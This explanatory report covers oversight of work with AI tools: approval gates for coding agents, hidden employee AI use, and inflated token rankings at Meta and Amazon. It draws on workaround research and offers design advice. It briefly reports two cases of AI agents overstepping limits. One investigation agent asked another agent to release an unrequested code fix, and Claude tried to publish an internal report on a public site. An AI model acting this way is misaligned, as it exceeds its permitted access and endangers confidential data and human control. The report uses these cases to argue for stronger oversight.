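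A smaller share of the code therefore has a person who knows it well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental picture of the codebase, and that one pull request had more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study who read every line did so because people in meetings needed answers from someone who understood the code. On a team without such a person, an investigator could use a log of fifty automated reviews to see what the agents had checked, but someone would still have to work out what the code did.

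Engineers are still held responsible for work they hand to agents. Kunsman told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." This is reasonable for an engineer who checks every action on a live system, but an engineer who approved a plan in the evening and went to bed is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone, since the classifier approved the individual actions and its maker wrote most of the rules.

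Requiring human approval can still work when the requests are rare and the decisions matter. Anthropic uses an agent to investigate faults in its live systems. The agent can write documents, read logs and post in the company's chat channels, but it can't change code. After an upgrade to its model, it messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it to release a fix, though nobody had told it to do so. The change needed a person's approval, and that person stopped it. Clinton concluded that the company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, and not rely on the instructions it is given.

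## Tracking how employees use AI: hidden use and inflated numbers

Managers can also use the logs of a coding agent's actions to see which employees use AI and how much. Some employees hide their AI use, for instance by working in tools the company can't monitor. Others run AI on unnecessary tasks to make their usage figures look better.

### Employees who hide their AI use

The broadest evidence on hidden use comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The study surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

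Among employees who used AI, 57 percent said they had not been open about it, for example by presenting AI-generated work as their own or by avoiding revealing that AI had helped. Forty-eight percent had put company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into a public AI tool. Fifty-six percent had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it. These percentages include people who had done these things only rarely.

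The researchers acknowledge that people may have understated their own misconduct, even though the answers were anonymous. The survey also predates the token rankings and most of the coding agents of 2026. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

Among employees who used AI, rule-breaking such as uploading company data was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67 percent), followed by workplaces with a policy guiding its use (56 percent) and those with no policy (33 percent). The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective, but the comparison leaves out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI. Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. At the one with a ban, 15 people use AI and ten of them upload company data. At the one with no policy, 60 use AI and 20 upload data. The rates among users are 67 and 33 percent, yet half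 as many people upload data at the company with the ban.

The survey gives only indirect evidence of why people hide their AI use. Seventy percent used free public tools and only 42 percent used tools from their employer, so many may have had no approved tool or preferred the public ones. Nearly half worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and people under more strain at work tended to report more careless use. Employees may also fear that a manager will think less of their work, as some specialists at Zeta worried about how managers would read their call records. Others may not want to wait for the company to approve a tool. The figures can't separate these reasons, which matters because a new approved tool would help people waiting for one but not those who fear being judged.

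### Written rules, training and firewalls

For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed one manager at each of 11 organizations, most of them in Sweden, about their rules for chatbots. Only three managers mentioned a formal policy document. Most companies announced their rules in meetings or by email, often in a single line about not sharing confidential information. Managers at smaller companies thought this worked well.

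Two companies found that developers were likely to overlook a policy stored on an intranet or shared drive, so they put it in the chatbot itself for people to read before getting access, though people can click past it without reading. Managers generally considered training more effective than pointing staff to a document. An IT services company in India repeats its training every six months and adapts it to each job, so that software testers practise on the kind of material they handle.

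The same company uses a firewall to block chatbots other than its own. Khojah and colleagues observe that technical blocks are easier to enforce than written rules but may hold back innovation or lead to workarounds. For instance, a developer could type a question into a personal phone, leaving the company with no control over the data and no record of it. Two companies, in aviation and car manufacturing, offered safer chatbots because they knew they had limited control over which tools engineers used. They hardly promoted these chatbots, largely because of the cost, so some engineers may not have known about them.

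A company that runs its own chatbot can also build a rule into it. The aviation company gave developers a version that blocks document uploads, while managers with a higher clearance can upload them. This prevents mistaken uploads even when developers forget the rule, but only if they use that chatbot.

None of the 11 companies' policies covered what happens to an employee who breaks the rules. Managers explained that the situation had not come up. Given the survey's figures, employees may have broken the rules without managers being told. Khojah and colleagues interviewed no ordinary staff and did not measure compliance, so the study is better evidence of what managers believe about training and firewalls than of how well these work.

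### Token rankings at Meta and Amazon

By 2026, the bigger worry at many technology companies was that employees used AI too little. Some began counting the tokens employees used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes, and each is about three-quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible.

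An employee at Meta built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that their total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the average. Munis estimates that this person's use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

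These totals don't show how much of the work was useful. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their count, and SemiAnalysis, a newsletter, describes employees setting agents to do research just to burn tokens. Neither account gives the number of people involved. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. If he is right, a high total could come from the company's best engineer or from someone running an agent in a loop.

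The employee took the ranking down two days after *The Information* reported on it in April. Meta said it had not asked for this. The company still had an official token dashboard for software engineers, and it had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

Amazon set a target of having more than 80 percent of its developers use AI each week, and internal leaderboards tracked their token use. In the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, employees said colleagues used MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, for unnecessary work to raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff that token figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were looking at the figures anyway.

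Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes an employee who inflated their rank after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. The employee explained that workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and called maximizing the output "the most fun I've had at work". Employees also admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated deliberately. The employees in Grudin's 1988 story had faked activity in much the same way.

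The reports about Amazon rely on a small number of mostly anonymous employees. They are good evidence that people gamed the ranking, but they don't show how many people did so or what share of the tokens those people wasted.

Amazon closed the ranking, called Kirorank, in late May, saying that the project had achieved its goal of raising awareness. But heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that employees had inflated their use and cost the company money. Amazon also said that a group of employees had built Kirorank, that the company had never formally approved it, and that it monitored tokens to understand costs, not to judge performance. That may accurately describe the policy, but an employee whose manager has complained about low AI use is likely to trust the complaint more than the company's statement.

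### From better software to a token count

Amazon wanted AI to help its developers build better software faster, but the results can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to AI. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company therefore relied in some cases on what it could count immediately, such as tool adoption, tokens and code changes.

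The weekly target measures whether a developer used AI at all, so one trivial question a week meets it. A token ranking counts how much text the model processed, so it rewards heavy use whatever the text was for.

Suppose one developer describes a fault precisely and an agent fixes it with 50,000 tokens. Another tells an agent to summarize the same folder repeatedly overnight, which uses 50 million. At the price Munis used, $5 per million tokens, the first job costs 25 cents and the second $250. The second developer would get a thousand times the credit in the ranking for a few minutes spent starting the loop, at the company's expense. If the first developer then learned to fix such faults with half the tokens, their score would fall.

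Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, connects the case to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A high token count may once have been a fair sign that an employee had found many uses for AI. After employees started competing for rank, or worrying about what managers would think of their count, a high count could just as easily come from a loop left running overnight.

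Amazon has adopted a replacement metric called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. Engineers should no longer be able to raise their numbers by using tokens on pointless tasks. They could still have the agent write small changes that would have been quicker to type by hand, and somebody has to decide which code is useful.

### Whether the behaviour defeats the purpose

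Employers track AI use for several reasons, and gaming undermines some of these goals much more than others. One goal is to get reluctant staff to try the tools. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, found that about 30 percent of developers have little or no trust in AI's output. Conaway (2026), writing for DORA in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, accepts that a ranking can encourage hesitant developers to experiment. Even gaming may partly serve this goal, since people learn something about automation by automating thousands of pointless prompts. But the company can no longer tell from the count how many people use AI in their actual work.

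Tracking could also help a company learn what works by identifying skilled users who can teach the rest. Inflated counts are especially harmful for this purpose because they put people with nothing to teach at the top of the list. Conaway also cites reports of developers keeping their best prompts to themselves to beat colleagues, as Alpha's consultants did with their expertise. Employees who hide their AI use can't share the good methods they find, either.

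Token counts remain accurate for controlling costs, because a wasted token costs as much as a useful one. The problem is rewarding people for spending. Costs can also rise without any gaming. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months (Fortune, 2026), but the coverage doesn't show how much of that was waste. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions approved case by case, according to SemiAnalysis. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also introduced caps.

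A usage cap removes the reason to inflate usage numbers, but it could bring back hidden use. An employee who reaches the limit halfway through a job might finish it in a free public chatbot and enter company data there. A narrower check on unusual spending may be enough. Shopify replaced its leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added automatic "circuit breakers" that catch runaway agents and flag sudden jumps in daily spending.

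TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* describes a spreadsheet in which about 350 Microsoft employees volunteered their AI spending. The median was around $300 a month, but one person reported $28,000 in 28 days. The sample is small and self-selected, and the highest figure may be a mistake. If a few people do spend far more than the rest, a company could question them about their bills without ranking everybody.

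Security is the weakest argument for counting tokens. A total doesn't show what data an employee gave the model, and it excludes public tools, just as Claude Code's approval rate excludes sessions that skip the prompts. A detailed log of approved tools would be more useful, but inflated use fills it with meaningless activity that an investigator would have to search through. Inflated use may also add to the danger, because every pointless task given to an agent that can act for an employee is another chance for it to do something harmful. MeshClaw, for example, can start code releases and sort email on an employee's behalf, and one Amazon employee told the Financial Times that its default security settings "terrified" them.

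Amazon still tracks how much its employees use AI. In October 2026 it published a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), with a revised description of the software engineer's job that puts results above the choice of tools. Tilo reports that the memo calls the metrics "deeply flawed" but says they have correlated well with the outputs that matter. Amazon tells managers to look at the bottom tenth of users to find out why AI isn't helping them, and at the top tenth to check that they are delivering more. This is a sensible way to use a doubtful number, because managers look into the reasons behind it instead of treating it as a score. The press accounts of the memo give no figures for the correlation, and even a strong one could weaken as people learn to raise their counts.

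The memo also tells engineers that if AI doesn't help their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and asks them to document the reasons and take them to their manager (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). This gives people an honest alternative to faking their use. But it also warns that individuals who don't adopt AI are falling behind, and says the metrics are appropriate for engineers thinking about their careers. It doesn't say whether formal reviews use the metrics. An engineer with a low count and a good reason for it still has to guess how a manager will take the explanation.

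## What separates the tools people used from the rituals

Amazon employees inflated a token count that took them no effort to record, while support specialists at Zeta typed detailed notes on their cases and came to depend on them. So the effort of recording can't be the only thing that separates a tool people use from one they game. The table below compares the main cases on nine features. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts. A dash means a feature doesn't apply, usually because the tool records work without requiring approval.

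| Case and result | Does the record help its keeper? | Part of the work or a second job? | Room for exceptions and shared work? | How many decisions? | Is each large enough to judge? | Can people afford to refuse? | Who reads it, and with what consequence? | What does the organization measure? | Does it want the check to bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Coordinator: people used some labels and ignored others | A little, as a list of open promises | Extra step in each message | Only in free-form notes | About one per message | Usually | Depends on rank | Colleagues, who can point to missed dates | Open and closed requests | Varied |
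| PF2 in the print shops: staff worked around it | No | Second job | Very little | – | – | – | The customer, at monthly audits | Jobs, time and materials | The customer wanted the reports |
| Notes at Alpha: mostly email | No, and the time was unbillable | Second job | Yes, free text | – | – | – | Strangers in other offices, who might take the credit | Users and databases | Yes, but appraisals rewarded billing |
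| Notes at Zeta: daily use | Yes, often within days | Part of the work | Yes, including handovers | – | – | – | Colleagues, and managers in appraisals | Calls and quality of notes | Yes |
| Barcode scanning: real catches, many workarounds | Yes, it can stop their own mistake | Part of the work, if the barcode scans | Poor for part-doses and multiple packets | One or more per dose | Yes | Not easily, with a patient waiting | The hospital, which learns little from the reasons given | Scans and overrides, some catches | Yes |
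| Drug alerts: doctors override most | Yes, when the danger is real | Interruption | Many ignore the patient's history | Many | Yes, with the history | Usually, by changing the drug | Unclear | Overrides | Mostly |
| Surgical checklist: large benefit in one study, no clear benefit in Ontario | Yes, if it prevents an error | Part of the work, said aloud | Hospitals can adapt it | 19 items per operation | Mostly | At the cost of a delay | In Ontario, the public | Completion | Varied |
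| Responsible-AI templates: teams skipped them or filled them in late | No | Second job | Questions often too general | One long form | Often too vague | At the cost of a deadline | Governance staff and clients | Completion | Governance staff did, project teams didn't |
| Cigna's denials: 1.2 seconds each | No | The whole task | No patient records | About 60,000 a month for one doctor | Yes, with the records | At the cost of a speed score | Managers, who scored speed | Speed | Little sign of it |
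| Draft One: nobody knows how carefully officers read | Yes, if the case goes to court | Part of writing the report | Yes, officers can edit | One per report | Yes, the officer was there | Yes, but rewriting takes time | Supervisors, prosecutors and courts | Signatures | Varied |
| Claude Code commands: users approved 97 percent | Rarely | Interruption | Only through rules, often very broad | Dozens or hundreds a day | Often not | Yes, but it holds up the agent | Usually only the developer | Approvals, and catches in one test | Varied |
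| Claude Code plans: users rejected 39 percent | Yes, through better code | Part of the work | Yes, in a written reply | One or a few per task | Yes | Yes, before any code exists | The developer | Rejections | The developer usually does |
| Token rankings: some staff inflated them | Only their rank | Automatic | No | – | – | – | Colleagues, and perhaps managers | Tokens | Not a check |

### Comparisons within one product or workplace

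Zeta and Cigna differ in almost every column, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered. Comparisons within one product or workplace are more useful.

Claude Code's users rejected plans 13 times as often as commands. The product was the same and many of the users probably were too, so carelessness and a general dislike of oversight don't easily explain the low refusal rate for commands. The decisions were different, though. According to Anthropic, developers who review commands face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. A plan covers a whole task, and developers review it before any code exists, when changing direction takes little work.

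A perfect reviewer would produce the same rates if 3 percent of commands and 39 percent of plans deserved refusal. Anthropic tested people with a planted command but reports no such test for plans. Researchers could hide a serious flaw in some plans and count how many developers notice it. That would show whether people judge large, infrequent decisions better or just edit them more.

The London and northern print sites had the same software, PF2, and the same contract and customer. London spread the trouble with PF2 across all its operators and the whole day, as Bowers and colleagues put it, while the northern site gave it to one administrator at a set time. Northern operators could work as usual because the administrator typed up the records, so the task didn't interrupt them. PF2 didn't fit the printing any better there, and the operators gained nothing more from its records.

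The same solution wouldn't work for an approval gate, which has to act before the mistake. The sites may also have differed in staffing or workload, and the study gives no figures for either.

Zeta's support staff left about half their calls out of the old database but recorded their cases step by step in the new one. They were doing the same job in the same department, so a general dislike of paperwork can't explain the gaps in the old database. In the new one, they wrote notes while working on a problem and used them to pick it up again later. But managers had also begun to appraise the notes, specialists had helped design the system, and the department had grown to 50 people, probably too many to follow one another's cases by talking. Any of these changes could have made a difference.

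### Testing the five explanations

The work-benefit gap accounts for more of the cases in the table than any other explanation. It fits Alpha, PF2, the responsible-AI templates, most command prompts and the European startup's preference for logs over diagrams.

Grudin recognized an exception that helps explain Zeta. A recorded voice message saves the speaker time but takes more of the listener's time, because people can't skim it. People accept this if everyone speaks and listens about equally. Similarly, a specialist at Zeta who wrote a note for a colleague might need one from that colleague the next day.

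The gap explains the hospital case less well. Nurses have a strong interest in giving the right drug, yet some scanned copies of patients' wristbands instead of the wristbands themselves. The token rankings are clearer evidence against this explanation, because staff inflated the figures even though software did the counting.

A poor fit between the tool and the work explains PF2 and many of the barcode workarounds. Martin and colleagues say that people usually respond to a poor fit by translating their work into the system's terms, perhaps afterwards, or by working around the system or ignoring it. Ferneley and Sobreperez, in *Resist, Comply or Workaround?*, found the same problem at a British fire service, where an officer said that completing the incident form was "just making the fire fit the form". But poor fit doesn't explain Alpha, where consultants could write almost anything in the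 database and mostly wrote nothing, or Cigna, where the software suited fast denials very well.

Suchman's argument that such systems discipline people fits best where the figures affect how others judge them. The token rankings are one example. Another is the fire service, which had to meet government targets for reaching a fire, and where crews running late pressed the "arrived" button before they got there. At a clothing-hire firm in the same study, workers scanned each other's garments to raise their personal counts. But Zeta's specialists mostly accepted close monitoring, and the printers kept recording their work on paper. Developers also stop reading command prompts when no manager is checking their answers.

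Limited attention helps explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but not why they missed most of them from the start. It also doesn't fit the gene-based painkiller warnings, which doctors kept accepting at a steady rate. Alpha's databases were empty for reasons unrelated to reviewer fatigue.

Decoupling describes what happened at Cigna and perhaps at the police departments that turned off checks on whether officers were reading, but not at the hospitals that wanted their scanners to work or with the governance team that coached data scientists to use its templates.

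Managers may not have intended a gap between policy and practice. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. An investigator who finds many unread approvals therefore still has to ask who knew about them and who benefited.

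Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* notes that demands for accountability increasingly push organizations to follow their own policies. This pressure should reduce open rule-breaking, but it could make means-ends decoupling more common.

### Where the explanations call for different remedies

Automatic recording should solve the problem if people resist keeping a record only because it is extra work. It won't help if they fear what managers will do with the record, and it may make things worse because they can no longer leave entries out. The token rankings support the second explanation. Zeta's managers had detailed records of individual performance but mostly used them to support staff, which suggests that how managers use records can matter more than how detailed the records are.

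The print shops could address the work-benefit gap by giving the logging to somebody paid to do it, or address the poor fit by changing PF2 so that an operator could log two processes at once. The northern sites did the first, which was enough to get the printing moving. Only changing the software could also have given managers an accurate live view.

When a tool fits the work poorly, it may also help to give people more room to describe exceptions in their own words. Somebody worried about decoupling might want to give them less, because vague entries make it easier to hide that nobody carried out a check. Winograd (1994) defends shared categories, and that defence also applies to a hospital auditor with thousands of free-text reasons to read. A short list of reasons with space for a note might help, but if most people choose "other", the list probably doesn't match their work.

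When reviewers approve decisions hastily because they are tired, a shorter queue may be enough to help. If they rush because their employer rewards speed, someone who doesn't share the employer's interest has to check a sample of the decisions.

### When a workaround protects the work

All five explanations can account for workarounds, and some workarounds make the result safer. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on about 300 articles to explain how people come to use them. Someone sees an obstacle to their own goal or the organization's. They think of ways around it, and the options they come up with depend on how well they understand the work. They weigh the benefits of each option against the effort and the chance of getting caught, and may also consider whether it is ethical. Then they choose one or none.

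Two of Alter's examples show why the same kind of workaround can be good or bad. Engineers knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they corrected for the fault by entering temperatures as though the pipes would run cold. In five nursing homes, software blocked orders for excessive doses of medicine. Staff entered several smaller doses that added up to the full amount instead of asking the doctor or pharmacist about the order, and so bypassed a check that might have caught a mistake.

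Ferneley and Sobreperez sort workarounds into harmless ones, essential ones, and ones that avoid a procedure people find burdensome. They accept that the same act can fit more than one group, depending on who judges it. For example, fire officers wrote some incident reports together from memory. The crews thought this gave a fuller account, but managers disliked it because they could not tell who had contributed what.

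The University of Groningen's *Digital workarounds* (2026) offers a clearer rule, based on a study of 116 professionals and managers at two hospitals. A workaround is harmful if it goes against both the software's intended use and the organization's intent. For example, a doctor who is unsure of a billing code might enter a random one to get on with the consultation and never correct it, so the hospital doesn't receive the right payment. If the doctor corrected the code that evening, the workaround would still go against the software's intended use, but not the hospital's intent.

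This rule is based on *When workarounds aggravate misfits in the use of electronic health record systems* (van Offenbeek, Vos and colleagues, 2024), which found that some workarounds make the original problem worse. Wrong codes leave the next user with worse data and more reason to avoid the system.

The rule works well only when the organization wants the right result. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors used PXDX much as the company expected, so by this rule they weren't working around anything. The fire service is a similar case. Crews sometimes recorded a burnt-out stolen car as spontaneous combustion because recording arson meant more work with the police. The false entries suited the service, which reported a misleading fall in arson to the public even though people at all levels of the service accepted that the true figures were much higher.

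An oversight tool is better judged by whether someone could still catch the error it is meant to catch. The northern printers' dockets pass this test for billing, because anyone could compare them with the invoices. A scan of a copied wristband fails it, because nobody could find the mistake from the log. A developer who carefully reads a blocked command before running it by hand has still checked it, and a short note would fill most of the gap in the log.

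It also matters whether people can be open about a workaround. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* finds that when colleagues see or hear about a workaround, and the organization has a suitable way to deal with it, it can become official practice or prompt somebody to fix the underlying problem. In *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore* (Beerepoot and van de Weerd, 2018), a Dutch hospital used a short summary of each workaround to choose among the four responses in the title. The summary covered why people used the workaround and what it improved or harmed, since the same workaround can save time and reduce quality. The trial examined only 12 workarounds on one ward, and one researcher worked for a consultancy that had the hospital as a client.

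*A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014) found that employees weigh the risks of a workaround against its benefits, so closer monitoring can discourage harmful ones. But it can also produce false records. Alter cites a company whose quality-control group required detailed project plans before the staff knew the details. Some staff entered invalid data to gain time, and the researcher who studied them warned that tighter control might lead to more invalid data.

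Alter also asked when software might be able to devise and carry out workarounds by itself. Anthropic has since described a case inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to get around the problem by publishing the report on a public code-sharing site, where anyone could have read it. The automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

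The cases suggest that people are more likely to keep a useful record if they need it themselves before the job is over. People also seem to judge decisions better when they have fewer to make, each one matters, they have the relevant evidence, and they can say no without suffering for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an overseer needs the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it. These conditions won't help much if the organization benefits when the check fails.

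These features are not a validated way to predict which tools will work. The cases come from work by researchers and journalists, who are unlikely to study a routine log that everyone fills in properly. Some tools may have succeeded despite sharing the weaknesses of PF2 or the templates.

Alter's theory has a similar limitation. He developed it to fit the examples he had found, many of which lacked the detail to confirm every step. He also found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered and rejected. Researchers also disagree about what a workaround is. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) found that studies sometimes used the word for different behaviours, which casts doubt on some of the theories built on them.

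Few of the studies were experiments, and neither Anthropic's planted command nor the test of vivid stories varied the features in the table one at a time in an ordinary workplace.

The features also tend to occur together, as they did at Zeta and Cigna. Even if each had only two possible values, nine features would allow 512 combinations, and the table has 13 rows.

The results are also hard to compare. Zeta measured success by daily use, Anthropic by the number of catches, and the surgical studies by deaths and complications. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but few of these studies measured that. For a fairer test, researchers could rate a group of new tools on the nine features before anyone starts using them, then plant the same kinds of error in each a year later and compare the catch rates with the ratings.

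## How to design oversight that people will use

An organization about to install an approval gate can't wait for researchers to run such a comparison. It has to decide now how many decisions to ask people to make, what to log, who may read the log, who approves, how to check the approvers, and how much time and power to give them. The evidence on these choices is uneven. Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for years and have good data. Research on who should approve software changes relies mostly on surveys, and much of the 2026 guidance on AI agents hasn't been tested in trials.

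### Ask for fewer and larger decisions

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's customer records to a new database, which takes 60 commands. An engineer could approve each command, or she could approve a plan (back up the records, copy them, check the copy, delete the originals) and have the agent stop once more before the deletion, which nobody can undo. With the plan, she would make two decisions instead of 60, both about things she can judge, such as whether the backup is reliable.

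The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian government. The report recommends sorting decisions in a similar way. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would see those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect.

The best evidence for this advice is indirect. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than commands, and practitioners listed more possible harms after reading vivid stories about their own systems. These findings suggest that people think harder about concrete questions, but neither shows that people catch more real problems when the decisions are larger.

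The main risk is that the agent departs from the plan after the engineer approves it. Reid and colleagues propose that software recheck the agent's authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handover to another agent. If the engineer approved the plan on Monday, the agent would still have to pass a new check before deleting the records on Thursday.

Teams should keep releases small even when they approve larger decisions. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, slow, formal approval leads software teams to release changes in bigger batches, which are more likely to fail. The engineer could approve the whole plan at once but have the agent move one region's customers at a time.

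### Capture the log automatically and make it useful to the people in it

The support specialists at Zeta typed their own notes because they needed them later. Software can record most of what an agent does, which saves engineers the typing but gives them no reason to care whether the log is right. They are more likely to notice gaps if they use the log themselves, for example to find out on Monday why the agent gave up on an approach on Friday.

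DORA recommends keeping reviews, comments and approvals in the platform where the team already develops its software. An auditor can then see who approved a change, and nobody has to type the same information into a second system, as the northern printers' administrator did.

Reid and colleagues suggest tools that search, group and summarize logs from many agents. When one agent passes work to another, the software would also write a short, readable note of the objective, the task, the agents involved and the relevant context. They propose these tools for reviewers, but an engineer tracing a fault could use them too. The best evidence that people will keep using such a log still comes from Zeta, but several other things changed there at the same time.

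Somebody has to build and maintain the tools for searching automatic logs, and the logs don't record why a person approved something. Asking for a reason at every approval would bring back the extra work, and judging by the hospitals' override logs, people would probably soon enter whatever closed the prompt fastest. It makes more sense to ask only when an engineer overrules a block, and only if somebody will read the answer.

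### Keep learning records apart from discipline

A log that engineers find useful will contain their doubts, dead ends and mistakes, which a manager can use against them. Critics therefore object that useful logs become surveillance. Amazon's experience with token counts supports the objection, since several employees did not trust the company's assurances about how it would use the counts.

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1975, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the programme followed a 1974 airline crash that revealed how little information people in aviation were sharing.

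The FAA decided that people would report more freely if someone else received the reports. As the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes, a pilot who strays into restricted airspace can send a report to NASA. NASA staff return the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it as a stamped receipt, keep no copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They then analyse the reports and publish what they learn. The FAA does not use a report to punish anybody unless it concerns a crime or an accident, and NASA passes those reports on with the names still attached.

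The receipt is also useful to the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

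AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. The programme reduces the work-benefit gap as well as the fear of punishment, because pilots get something in return for a little extra work. The limits are sensible, since a promise never to punish anyone would also protect reckless pilots.

The FAA reports no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, but its circular doesn't estimate how many accidents the programme has prevented. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. It is hard to ask follow-up questions once the names have been removed.

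A company could copy much of this. An engineer who had approved a command that exposed customer data could report it within a few days to a safety team outside her line of management. The team would remove the names and tell everybody what kind of command had exposed the data. The audit log would keep the names for investigators, under separate rules about who could open it. The company could still discipline an employee who had leaked the data deliberately. Managers would not get a ranking of individuals from either record.

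A company's version would be weaker than the original because its safety team answers to the same chief executive as everybody else, and in a team of eight, colleagues can often guess who made a mistake. The company could pay an outside firm to receive the reports. It could also collect less data. An investigator tracing a fault needs to know what the agent did and who approved it, but not how fast the engineer types.

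These measures won't reassure employees whose managers have broken such promises before. But restricting a log before anyone uses it is a better response to the risk of surveillance than having no log. An engineer wrongly blamed for a deletion may need the log to clear her name, as Zeta's specialists did when customers complained.

### Put approval with close peers

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a committee that decides whether each change may go live. Research that DORA presented in 2019 linked approval by an outside board or a senior manager to slower and less effective software delivery. The researchers found no evidence that such approval was linked to fewer failed changes. They recommend that a colleague review each change while the author is still working on it, with automated tests to catch faults early.

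A teammate who worked on the same code last week may see at once that a change will break the refunds page. The board sees the change perhaps two weeks later, as one item on a long agenda, and its members may never have opened the code.

*The New Change Management*, by the technology consultancy Forrester, reports a similar result from separate research. Sending every change to a board was not associated with better availability, better business results or fewer failures. But effective change management in general was associated with better availability, so the finding doesn't support dropping controls altogether.

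Boards also seem to reject few changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) quotes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that boards had approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed and that some firms' boards had rejected none in 2019. Teams may fix or withdraw weak changes when they know a board will look at them, so the article goes too far when it treats a 100 percent approval rate as proof that there is no control. The figures on failed changes are better evidence than approval rates.

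Both sets of research are correlational, so boards may look worse than they are if companies set them up because their changes keep failing. DORA warns that adding a board in response can make things worse, since slower approval leads to bigger batches, which cause more failures and then more demands for approval. This is a reason to be wary of the senior sign-off that Amazon reportedly considered. DORA also found that teams performed better when they understood the existing approval process.

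Peer review takes up colleagues' time. Two people who built a system together may also share a blind spot or find it awkward to reject each other's work. Some decisions need a wider view, so DORA would keep the board for coordinating teams and for questions such as whether an early launch is worth the risk.

Regulations commonly require someone other than the author to approve a change. With a coding agent, it is less clear who the author is. If the engineer who assigned the task is also the only approver, the log can list the agent as author and the engineer as approver, although only one person was involved. Approval by a teammate would serve the purpose of the rule better.

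### Test reviewers with planted problems

Airports have long used seeded tests. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the false image. An approval gate could work the same way. An engineer who refused a planted command would learn that it was a test and then decide on the real command.

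Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The tests were taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners stopped 79 percent of these attempts. Screeners whose scores on the planted images were higher by one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. The planted images therefore measure a real skill, even though screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

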